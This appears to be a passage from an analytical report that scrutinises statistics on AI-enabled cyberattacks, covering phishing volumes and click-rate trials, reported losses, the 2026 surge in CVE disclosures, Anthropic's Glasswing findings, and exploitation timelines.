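CrowdStrike counted attacks instead of files and got a far more alarming number. Its 2026 report gives an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) changed this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" in the headline of its press release. Palmer (2026) reported in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

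The two wordings mean different things. Under the report's wording, an attack counts because of who carried it out. If a group uses AI to translate one phishing lure and then carries out 50 attacks without AI, all 51 attacks can count. The report's chapter on AI doesn't define an AI-enabled adversary or give the number of attacks for either year.

The total can also grow because more groups adopt AI. Suppose two groups each carry out 100 attacks a year. Only one uses AI in the first year, and both do in the second. If CrowdStrike classifies groups year by year, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 100 to 200, although neither group attacks more often. CrowdStrike adds that most attackers who adopted AI increased their volume, so reclassification is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But investigators also have more chances to catch busy groups using AI, and the report has no comparable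 figure for groups that don't use it.

Counting attacks is still better than counting files. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020, so even a complete list of AI malware would miss most of what the company detects. CrowdStrike is also more cautious in its report than in the headline, finding that AI mainly improves existing techniques and that LAMEHUG, Russian malware that gets commands from a language model while it runs, was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware.

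Some of the 89% may well be throughput uplift. Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members get hired under false identities, used AI to create fake personas, manage several accounts at once and do the work its members were hired for. Its activity doubled in 2025. AI is a plausible reason, because each of those tasks would otherwise take a person's time, but CrowdStrike's figures cannot show how much the group's activity would have grown without it.

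## Phishing volumes, click rates and losses

Phishing often needs no malware, so it is counted separately. Researchers have also measured some of the steps between sending a message and stealing money, including how many people click when an AI writes the email.

### A million phishing sites a quarter

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) publishes a quarterly count of phishing attacks, in which each "attack" is a website. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes the method. Members of the public forward phishing emails, and member companies submit both emails and web addresses. A phisher can advertise one site through thousands of customised addresses, so APWG reduces the addresses to their common base and counts each site once. This avoids much of the repetition that inflates malware totals. But a site advertised in ten emails counts the same as one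 advertised in ten million, so the count is a poor guide to how many messages people receive.

The 2020 and 2022 figures below come from Digital Transactions' *No Slowdown for Record-Breaking Phishing Attacks*. The 2023 to 2025 figures come from two APWG press releases (APWG, 2025; APWG, 2026).

| Period | Phishing attacks (sites) |
|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 230,554 |
| Q2 2022 | 1,097,811 |
| Q3 2022 | 1,270,883 |
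| Q2 2023 | 1.28 million |
| 2024, average quarter | 940,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,003,924 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| Q3 2025 | 892,494 |
| Q4 2025 | 853,244 |
| Q1 2026 | 971,181 |
| Q2 2026 | 1,069,681 |

The number of recorded phishing attacks more than quintupled in the two and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In the second quarter of 2026, it was 16% lower than in the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before the release. June 2026 had 425,808 attacks, the most in any month since April 2023 but fewer than in August 2022.

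A flat count of phishing sites doesn't rule out an effect from AI. Phishers may be sending more messages per site, or moving to channels that the count covers poorly. One APWG member saw phishing by text message rise 40% in one quarter, and phishing by phone call rise 20%. Collection has also become harder because some email systems now stop users from forwarding phishing messages to APWG. The count had already dropped once when Freenom closed, which was unrelated to how phishing messages were written.

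APWG also counts campaigns, which it distinguishes by email subject line. AI could inflate this measure most easily, since a chatbot can reword a subject line endlessly. The number of campaigns fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second, even though AI models did not get worse and then improve over that period.

Other organisations' figures depend just as much on the unit counted. Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数が増加* (2026) shows that phishing reports to Japan's anti-phishing council rose 24.5% in August 2026, while the number of web addresses in them fell 8.0%. In Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), reports rose 43% between the quarter ending in April 2026 and the one ending in July. There were about three reports for every two attacks in the earlier quarter, so a rise in reports can mean that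 more people noticed the same sites.

Some recent figures suggest a real increase in email phishing. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise at the end of September 2026, after the last quarter in APWG's data. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint detected 4.5 times as much phishing in Europe as a year earlier, and 1.5 times as much worldwide. AI might explain part of that gap, since foreign criminals used to find it harder to write convincing German or Polish than English. A change in Proofpoint's European customers, or a few large campaigns, could produce the same gap.

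### The 1,265% increase

A far larger figure comes from SlashNext (2023), which sells email and messaging protection. It reported a 1,265% increase in malicious phishing emails "since the launch of ChatGPT", or nearly 14 times as many. The data ran from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. If SlashNext compared the first of those quarters with the last, two of the three months in its baseline came before ChatGPT, which is reasonable for a before-and-after comparison. But a single quarter is a short baseline, and an unusually quiet one would exaggerate the increase.

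More seriously, Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext reported an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day without disclosing how many emails it had analysed to find them. People send around 350 billion emails a day worldwide, so 31,000 is about one in 11 million. If SlashNext had doubled its customers during the year, its detections could have doubled too, even if each customer received no more phishing than before.

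The starting point may have been small. If the daily number grew by equal steps over the four quarters, averaged 31,000 and ended at 13.65 times its initial level, it would have risen from roughly 4,200 to 58,000. This estimate assumes that SlashNext's "attacks" and "emails" are the same thing, which may be wrong. But if the base was near 4,200, a few large new customers or one persistent campaign could have changed the percentage substantially.

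APWG's count rose by less than 1% between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. Both results could be correct, because SlashNext counted emails and APWG counted sites, but only if phishers sent many times more emails for each site. Neither count identifies who wrote the emails. SlashNext supported its claims about AI with research on criminal forums and a survey of more than 300 security professionals, but neither can show how many of the additional emails came from a chatbot.

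### Half of spam, a seventh of payment fraud

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied that question directly, using emails from the security company Barracuda. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, AI had generated 51% of the spam in the data and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC), fraud in which someone impersonates a boss or a supplier and asks an employee for money.

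Nobody can be sure who wrote a given criminal email, so the researchers checked their detector on emails from before ChatGPT's release. Their data began nine months before the release, in February 2022, and people almost certainly wrote all the emails from those months. The share of these emails that the detector flagged as AI-written therefore gave the researchers its false-positive rate. They also tested detection methods on emails they had generated with language models, and used the most precise method to calculate the published shares of AI-written email.

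The general relation between what a detector flags and the true share is:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

For example, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of human emails and catches 80% of AI emails, a flagged share of 51% implies a true share of about 63%. A precise detector that misses some AI text gives a low estimate, and the researchers call theirs conservative. The estimate could still be too high if people have begun to write more like chatbots since 2022, which would raise the false-positive rate without affecting the old emails used to measure it. The data also includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so if AI helps messages get past filters, the share among those that reach people could be higher.

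Even an accurate 51% would not measure uplift. Spammers could already copy old templates, use translation software or pay someone to write their emails. If half of them switch to a chatbot but send as many messages and fool as many people as before, the AI share rises from zero to 50% with no uplift.

The text of the emails fits this kind of substitution fairly well. The AI emails were more formal and had fewer errors, but conveyed no more urgency than the human ones. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". Some also used it to write several versions of one message, apparently to see which worked best. That could bring attackers a real gain, but it also inflates counts of distinct messages, because each version is counted separately.

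The lower share for BEC is harder to interpret. A single BEC email can bring in tens of thousands of dollars, so if AI text were much more persuasive, these criminals would have had the strongest reason to adopt it. Their slow uptake suggests that better prose would not have helped them much, but they may also have been cautious about changing a method that already paid well.

### Do people click more when AI writes the email?

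A controlled trial can separate the effect of better-written phishing emails from the effect of sending more of them. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known result. In that trial, 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-written spear phishing emails, which are tailored to their targets, against 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

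The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, by offering a $5 gift card. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails and assigned them at random to four groups. The AI tool, which mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, then composed and sent an email based on it.

| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Generic, adapted from real spam | 12% |
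| Human expert | One research invitation, suited to students and academics | 54% |
| AI | Written for the individual | 54% |
| AI with human checks | Written for the individual, corrected where necessary | 56% |

For measuring uplift, the relevant comparison is between the AI and the human expert, whose emails had the same click rate, 54%. The control email's rate was 12%, but that email was generic and the AI emails were personalized, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using AI. The security company Adaptive Security nonetheless writes that the gap "directly translates to higher breach frequency". The AI's advantage over the expert was its lower cost. The study's preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), puts the AI's cost at about four cents per email and reports that doing the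 same research and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per target.

The groups were also very small. The percentages fit 14 of 26 people clicking on the AI emails and 3 of 26 on the control emails. With 14 out of 26, the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 71%, so AI emails described as "on par with human experts" could be substantially better or worse. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reported an earlier trial with 112 people, in which 30–44% clicked on emails by GPT and 69–79% on emails written with a human expert method. AI appears to have caught up between the two trials, but the click rate for the human experts' emails also fell by at least 15 points, which cannot be due to better AI.

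A much larger trial found lower click rates, with human-written emails clearly ahead of AI-written ones. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. The AI again worked from public web pages, but this time the researchers used small models running on their own hardware. A senior researcher wrote 100 emails from the same kind of information, with seven minutes for each.

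| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

The two generic emails directly test substitution, and AI made no measurable difference. The test is imperfect because one email was a survey invitation and the other a password warning. Czybik and colleagues also review three earlier trials of generic AI phishing, with 9,129 to 36,699 participants each. In one, AI emails matched human ones at a university, and in another they sometimes beat traditional phishing.

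Among people with information about them online, personalisation by AI raised the click rate by a factor of less than two over generic emails. The study's headline result is that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but that comparison mixes two populations. Only people with public information could receive a personalised email, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. About 600 people with public information were sent generic emails as a check, and 3.3% to 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and on how much information was available, with an average of about 6%.

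The AI's emails were least effective with the third of recipients with the longest profiles, apparently because it paraphrased the details until little personal remained. Stronger models might not make this mistake, and both trials used models that are now well behind the best available. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every click rate.

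The human emails were more than twice as effective per email, but nearly 12 hours of skilled work produced only 24 clicks. The AI emails produced 330 clicks at less than three cents per email, or about 30 cents per click. That is substantial throughput uplift for an attacker who wants to reach as many people as possible, but a spy with one target would still have done better to write the email personally.

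### From clicks to profit

After a click, the victim still has to enter a password or open a file before the attacker can steal anything, and even then a second login step, an alert colleague or a bank may stop the theft. In both trials, the emails also had help getting past spam filters. Heiding and colleagues edited the control email until common email programs accepted it, and the university exempted the training server from its filter, though the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers exposed to it. Other studies stop before the click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked, and warns against treating the answers as a measure of real attack success.

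Heiding and colleagues used a model to estimate profits from click rates. They assumed that a successful phish brings in $136, based on industry estimates. For the share of clicks that lead to a payout, they used marketing conversion rates, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. They then subtracted what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job. At Russian wages and the median conversion rate, AI phishing earned about $95 an hour more than a job would, while the human expert earned $2 less. They conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

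That conclusion depends heavily on the 54% click rate. With the university trial's 10% rate and the rest of the model unchanged, the gain falls from $95 an hour to about $11. At American wages, a gain of $66 an hour becomes a loss of $18. AI phishing may still pay better than the alternatives, but by much less than the study suggests. Nobody knows whether criminals turn clicks into money as often as online shops do.

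A simpler calculation shows why volume, click rate and payout need separate measurements:

$$\text{profit per 1,000} = 1{,}000 \times (\text{click rate} \times \text{share of clicks that pay} \times \text{payout} - \text{cost per message})$$

Suppose a phisher sends 100,000 messages a month at one cent each. If 4% of recipients click and 1% of those clicks lead to a $200 payout, a thousand messages cost $10 and bring in $80. The numbers are hypothetical, but the click rates of 4% and 10% are close to those in the university trial.

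| Change | Messages a month | Profit per 1,000 | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $70 | $7,000 |
| Ten times as many messages | 1,000,000 | $70 | $70,000 |
| Ten times as many, click rate falls to 0.4% | 1,000,000 | −$2 | −$2,000 |
| Personalised by AI: click rate 10%, cost four cents | 100,000 | $160 | $16,000 |
| Better targets: payout $1,000 | 100,000 | $390 | $39,000 |

In the second row, the rise in message count reflects a large, real gain. In the third, the count rises just as much, but the phisher loses money because the extra messages reach people who ignore them. In the last two rows, profit more than doubles with no extra messages. If every message in the table led to the same website, APWG would record one attack in each row.

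### Reported losses

The main public source on losses in the United States is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. According to APWG, the center recorded more than $3 billion in losses from business email compromise (BEC) for 2025, and many more losses went unreported.

Underreporting can distort trends as well as totals. If 10% of victims report their losses this year and 15% do next year, reported losses rise by half even if criminals steal the same amount. A publicity campaign, or an insurer that requires a report, could cause such a rise. The mix of victims who report may also change, and because a few very large thefts can dominate a year's total, that total can depend heavily on whether the companies that suffered them report their losses.

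Complaint counts also get misreported. Heiding and colleagues write that the centre received over 200% more phishing complaints in 2023 than in 2019, but the counts they give, around 115,000 and 300,000, amount to an increase of about 160%. Only the last year of that four-year period came after the release of ChatGPT.

Figures for attempted theft are published sooner but are less stable. The security company Fortra, an APWG member, found that BEC emails asking for a wire transfer rose 88% between the first and second quarters of 2026. The average request rose 45%, to $61,732, so criminals asked for about 2.7 times as much money in total. Much of the increase in emails came from one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching. Fortra's figures do not show how many companies paid.

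Break-ins are another outcome to track. Johnson (2026) reports in *IR trends Q3 2026* that phishing was the most common way attackers got in, among the intrusions Cisco's Talos team investigated between July and September 2026. This confirms that phishing still works, but phishing can rank first whether the number of break-ins doubles or halves.

None of the loss figures separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. Multiplying the $3 billion in losses by the 14% of BEC emails written by AI does not estimate the harm AI caused, because the result, $420 million, assumes that AI emails succeed as often as human ones and lead to losses of the same size. It also assumes that without AI the criminals would have sent nothing, when most of them could have written the email themselves.

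## The 2026 surge in reported vulnerabilities

Instead of tricking people, attackers can often break in through software flaws. The number of flaws added to the public CVE catalogue each month more than doubled between January and August 2026, a far steeper rise than in Kaspersky's malware count or APWG's count of phishing sites. AI almost certainly caused part of this rise. But most people who report flaws want them fixed, so the rise mainly reflects how AI has helped defenders.

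### How a flaw becomes a CVE

A flaw usually gets its number in four steps.

1. Someone finds a possible flaw, by reading the code, by testing the program or, increasingly, by asking an AI model to do both.
2. The finder reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, and usually sets a date for making the details public.
3. The maintainers check the report and write a fix if the flaw is real.
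4. An organisation with authority to issue CVE numbers assigns one and publishes a record.

Criminals and spies have no reason to report the flaws they find, so those flaws get a number only if a defender also finds them or catches the attackers using them. Many flaws that defenders find never get a number either. Cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting one, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Some maintainers of open-source software publish a fix but no advisory.

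The number of CVEs in a year is therefore roughly a product of three factors:

$$N = F \times d \times r$$

Here $F$ is the number of undiscovered flaws in the world's software, $d$ is the share that defenders find and report that year, and $r$ is the share of those that get a number. AI can raise $d$ a great deal even if no attackers use AI.

Publication rules can also shift when flaws become public. The AI company Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a serious flaw, but it will give them only 30 days for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Serious flaws that it reports in December 2026 and in February 2027 will reach their deadlines in March 2027, so two months of findings could become public in one month, even if Anthropic finds flaws at a steady rate.

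### From 5,045 a month to 10,740

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. The group's monthly count of new disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). In September, experts expected about 96,000 CVEs for the whole year. By 9 November there were already 93,450, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The French technology site Clubic reported more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025.

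Annual submissions to the US government's National Vulnerability Database had already risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier. The sharper rise came later in 2026, when AI models had become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the beginning of 2025, and over 85% in 2026.

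The share of the surge that AI caused is harder to measure, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws found with AI. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, could attribute only 442 of the year's 93,450 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5%. Google found that many of the new disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. The research group Epoch AI counts only flaws reported by 21 notable organisations, to keep out noisy submissions. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase it sees.

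Some of the new flaws are serious. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that monthly disclosures of flaws Google rates as high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. They grew faster than the total but still make up only 3% of it. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers pointing their AI agents at critical software, so it is not a sign that AI naturally finds worse flaws.

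### 495 exploited flaws

VulnCheck also keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 KEVs in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVEs grew by 45%. The ratio of new KEVs to new CVEs was 1.4%, and the two growth rates imply that it had been about 1.8% six months earlier. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

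The 1.4% divides the 495 KEVs by the number of new CVEs, but 148 of those KEVs had been public for more than a year before anyone reported exploitation. Because those 148 belong to earlier years' CVEs, the ratio is not the share of new flaws that attackers exploited, though people often read it that way. When new CVEs surge, the denominator rises at once, while exploitation of those flaws may follow months or years later. The ratio would then fall for a while even if attackers eventually exploited the same share as before.

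The size of this effect depends on how long exploitation takes to appear. Among the 884 KEVs that VulnCheck added in 2025, 38% had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication and 64% within a year. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 2% of all flaws, with the same delays. The share with known exploitation would be about 0.8% one month after publication and about 1.3% after a year. Comparing flaws published a month ago with those published a year ago would then show an apparent fall of about 40%, even though the rate of exploitation had not changed. The true delays are probably longer, because earlier years produced fewer CVEs, which leaves fewer old flaws in the 2025 data.

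A fairer comparison gives attackers the same amount of time to exploit each flaw. VulnCheck found that, within 31 days, attackers had exploited roughly 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026. The equivalent figures were 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. Early exploitation barely changed while the number of CVEs rose sharply. This is good evidence that most of the additional flaws were of no immediate use to attackers, but weak evidence of how many they will use later.

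### Flaws that AI found

VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with help from AI, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The list combines VulnCheck's own record of Anthropic's discoveries with data from a Berkeley research initiative (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). VulnCheck says that 1.3% closely matches the overall exploitation rate, and concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others.

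This compares a true share with the 1.4% ratio, which is inflated because it counts exploited flaws from earlier years. At most 347 of the 495 KEVs could have come from CVEs published in the first half of 2026, since the others had been public for a year or more. About 35,000 CVEs were published in those months, so no more than 1.0% of them could have had known exploitation by the end of June. If most of the AI-found flaws were equally recent, attackers had exploited them somewhat more often than average. But 14 cases are too few to be sure, because the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

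Even a precise figure would be weak evidence of uplift, because defenders found all of these flaws. In the 14 cases, attackers used discoveries that someone else had made and published. If a criminal uses AI to find a flaw and then exploits it, the flaw will probably enter the KEV list with no mention of AI. The first zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI would be significant, but it would add only one to the total.

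### What happened to 23,019 findings

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects. In May it began publishing a record of the results, which listed 23,019 findings. By the time of VulnCheck's study in July, 126 of those findings had become published CVEs, and attackers were known to have exploited one, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost.

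The figure of 23,019 counts unchecked findings, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis". Progress through the later stages depends on how quickly people can work. The drop from 23,019 to one therefore does not prove that the warnings about AI were exaggerated, although VulnCheck drew roughly that conclusion. The figures that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November show which stages the findings had reached.

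| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| CVE records issued | 230 |

The stages do not form a strict sequence. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. It had also not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws. Anthropic says human review limits the pace.

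VulnCheck's November update counts 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, nearly twice the 230 on the dashboard, because it also searches sources such as advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. VulnCheck knows of two that have been exploited. It also says that Anthropic's findings have led to only 217 fixes, a figure repeated in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the 217 to one status label in Anthropic's public record. The dashboard's count, which is also public, includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, and is almost three times as large, at 629.

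The two companies also mean different things by "duplicate". VulnCheck saw duplicates rise from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. In Anthropic's record, the label means that two of its own findings were the same flaw. After removing the duplicates, Anthropic reported fewer disclosures in November than it had in October.

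VulnCheck's claims about quality are better supported. The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the total, and the confirmed findings include flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

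None of this measures what the model could do for an attacker. When a maintainer fixes a flaw before anyone abuses it, the project has worked, and the count of exploited flaws stays at zero. A criminal with the same model would keep the best findings secret. The CyberGym results are better evidence of capability because the benchmark tests how many known flaws a model can find, regardless of what happens to those flaws afterwards.

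### Two lists of exploited flaws

Google's data seem to show a much stronger rise in exploitation than VulnCheck's. Google recorded 141 vulnerabilities exploited between January and August 2026, more than the 127 for all of 2025. The table converts both companies' 2026 figures to annual rates.

| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws, 2025 | 884 | 127 |
| Exploited flaws, 2026 | 495 in six months | 141 in eight months |
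| Annual rate, 2026 | 990 | 212 |
| Change from 2025 | +12% | +67% |

VulnCheck's total for 2025 is seven times Google's, so most of the flaws on VulnCheck's list cannot be on Google's. VulnCheck adds a flaw when evidence of exploitation first appears, however old the flaw is. It takes that evidence from many sources, and in the first half of 2026, 79 of them were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw. Google's 141 flaws all became public and came under attack within the same eight months. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its count of zero-days for 2025 combines its own research with reliable public reports, may not capture every case, and may be revised as past incidents come to light.

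These rules favour different kinds of attack. A third of VulnCheck's KEVs were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plugins. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that monitor WordPress, were first to report 90 of the 495. If both had stopped work at the end of 2025 and nobody else had reported those cases, the same attacks would have given VulnCheck a total of 405, a 10% fall from the previous half-year instead of a 10% rise.

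Even a count of exploited flaws depends on who is watching and what they choose to record. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a third list, which is far shorter. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers to see who attacks them, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 of its new KEVs on those computers. Only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list.

Google's smaller list does show a worrying rise in the exploitation of high-risk flaws. Attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rates as high-risk in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, an annual rate of about 113. They exploited 99 other flaws in 2025 and 66 in those eight months, an unchanged annual rate, so the whole increase came from the high-risk group. The ratings are Google's own, and part of the shift could come from how its analysts apply them, but a fourfold rise is too large to dismiss for that reason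 alone.

Most of the growth also came from n-days, flaws for which a fix is already public. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that exploited flaws of all kinds rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose from eight to 11. That means n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. August, with 22 zero-days, also raised the 2026 average a lot. The other seven months averaged about nine or ten.

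AI could plausibly explain the n-days. An attacker can locate a flaw by comparing the program's code before and after the fix, then write an exploit and use it on anyone who has not updated. Language models are good at reading code, and Google says attackers may be using them to speed up this work. If so, the surge in disclosures also gives attackers more fixes to study. But Google's evidence is a pattern in the totals, and neither list records how an attacker developed an exploit or how much time or money that took.

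### Are attackers getting faster?

VulnCheck found that the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of KEVs with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. The first change suggests that attackers got faster and the second suggests that they got slower, but VulnCheck's breakdown by age shows how both can be true.

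| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| Over 2 years | 26% | 19% |

The share exploited within a month was almost the same in both periods, at 38% and 39%. The median fell because fewer of the KEVs were old. A surge in new CVEs could cause that by itself. Suppose attackers start exploiting 100 recent flaws and 100 old ones in a year. If the number of recent flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share of them, the next year's list will have 200 recent flaws and 100 old ones. The median time to exploitation will fall, even though attackers take just as long to exploit each flaw.

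The increase in the row for 1 to 31 days is harder to dismiss. The row contained 80 flaws in all of 2025 and 75 in six months of 2026, so the pace nearly doubled. This fits Google's account of attackers turning fixes into exploits more quickly. Small shifts in dates may account for part of the increase, since a case moves from the first row to the second if the CVE comes out a few days earlier or someone notices the attack a few days later. Together, the first two rows grew by only about 14% on an annual basis.

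Google's and VulnCheck's figures differ on whether attacks that occur before a fix is available are becoming more common. Google's monthly averages for zero-days imply a rise of nearly 40%, while VulnCheck's closest equivalent, exploitation on or before the day the CVE is published, fell by about 9% at an annual rate. Both may be right, because Google's figures include July and August and VulnCheck's do not, and a fix can come out before or after the CVE. Someone citing only one of these figures could therefore argue either that attackers are getting faster or that they are slowing down.

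### When volume is itself a danger

The best argument for watching the CVE count is that defenders have limited time to patch. People have to write each fix, then test it and install it on every affected system. If flaws are reported faster than people can patch them, more of the dangerous ones will stay unpatched, even if attackers have not improved.

A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose an organisation faces $V$ flaws a year and can patch $C$ of them, attackers exploit $E$, and the organisation cannot tell in advance which ones those will be. On average, the number of exploited flaws that it leaves open is:

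$$\text{exploited and unpatched} = E \times \left(1 - \frac{C}{V}\right)$$

| | Flaws | Patched | Exploited | Exploited and unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 800 | 10 | 2 |
| Twice the flaws, same number exploited | 2,000 | 800 | 10 | 6 |
| Twice the flaws, same share exploited | 2,000 | 800 | 20 | 12 |
| Same share exploited, but those patched first | 2,000 | 800 | 20 | 0 |

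If the number of flaws doubles and the exploited share stays constant, the organisation's exposure becomes six times as large. Even if attackers exploit no more flaws than before, as VulnCheck's 31-day figures suggest for early 2026, exposure triples because patching the extra flaws takes time that would have gone to the dangerous ones. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the organisation cannot identify the exploited flaws in time. If it could, it would need to patch only 20 of the 2,000, as the last row shows.

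Glasswing is a partial test of whether maintainers can keep up with reported flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629. Between those dates, reports arrived more than six times as fast as fixes, and the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

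Some of that backlog is harmless, since many of the later reports went out unchecked and maintainers may reasonably postpone fixing minor flaws. But the volume of reports is straining maintainers. Several asked Anthropic to slow down, and Cornelißen reports that curl's maintainers now take reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what they call an "avalanche". A public report saves them the work of handling it in secret, but attackers can read it too.

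A backlog of private reports is dangerous only if attackers can find the same flaws. Anthropic says this is becoming more likely because it sees a higher rate of rediscovery as models improve, and gives that as its reason for shortening the deadline to 30 days. A shorter deadline limits how long a flaw stays secret and unfixed, but makes it more likely that the details will come out before a fix. Anthropic will extend the deadline for flaws that cannot be fixed so quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

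Installing fixes is a separate bottleneck, and the official advice is to patch the most dangerous flaws first. A 2026 CISA directive recommends acting within as little as three days when a flaw is already under attack, easy to exploit automatically, or exposed to the internet. Even that deadline can leave little margin. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw a group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups were exploiting it within a week.

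Prioritising cannot protect everyone, since attackers had already begun to exploit 23% of VulnCheck's KEVs by the day the CVE was published. For the rest, prioritising weakens the link between the number of flaws and the danger. The doubling of the monthly total matters to a security team planning its staffing for 2027, but the team would face the same workload if no attacker had ever used AI.

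## 832 banned accounts sorted by attack technique

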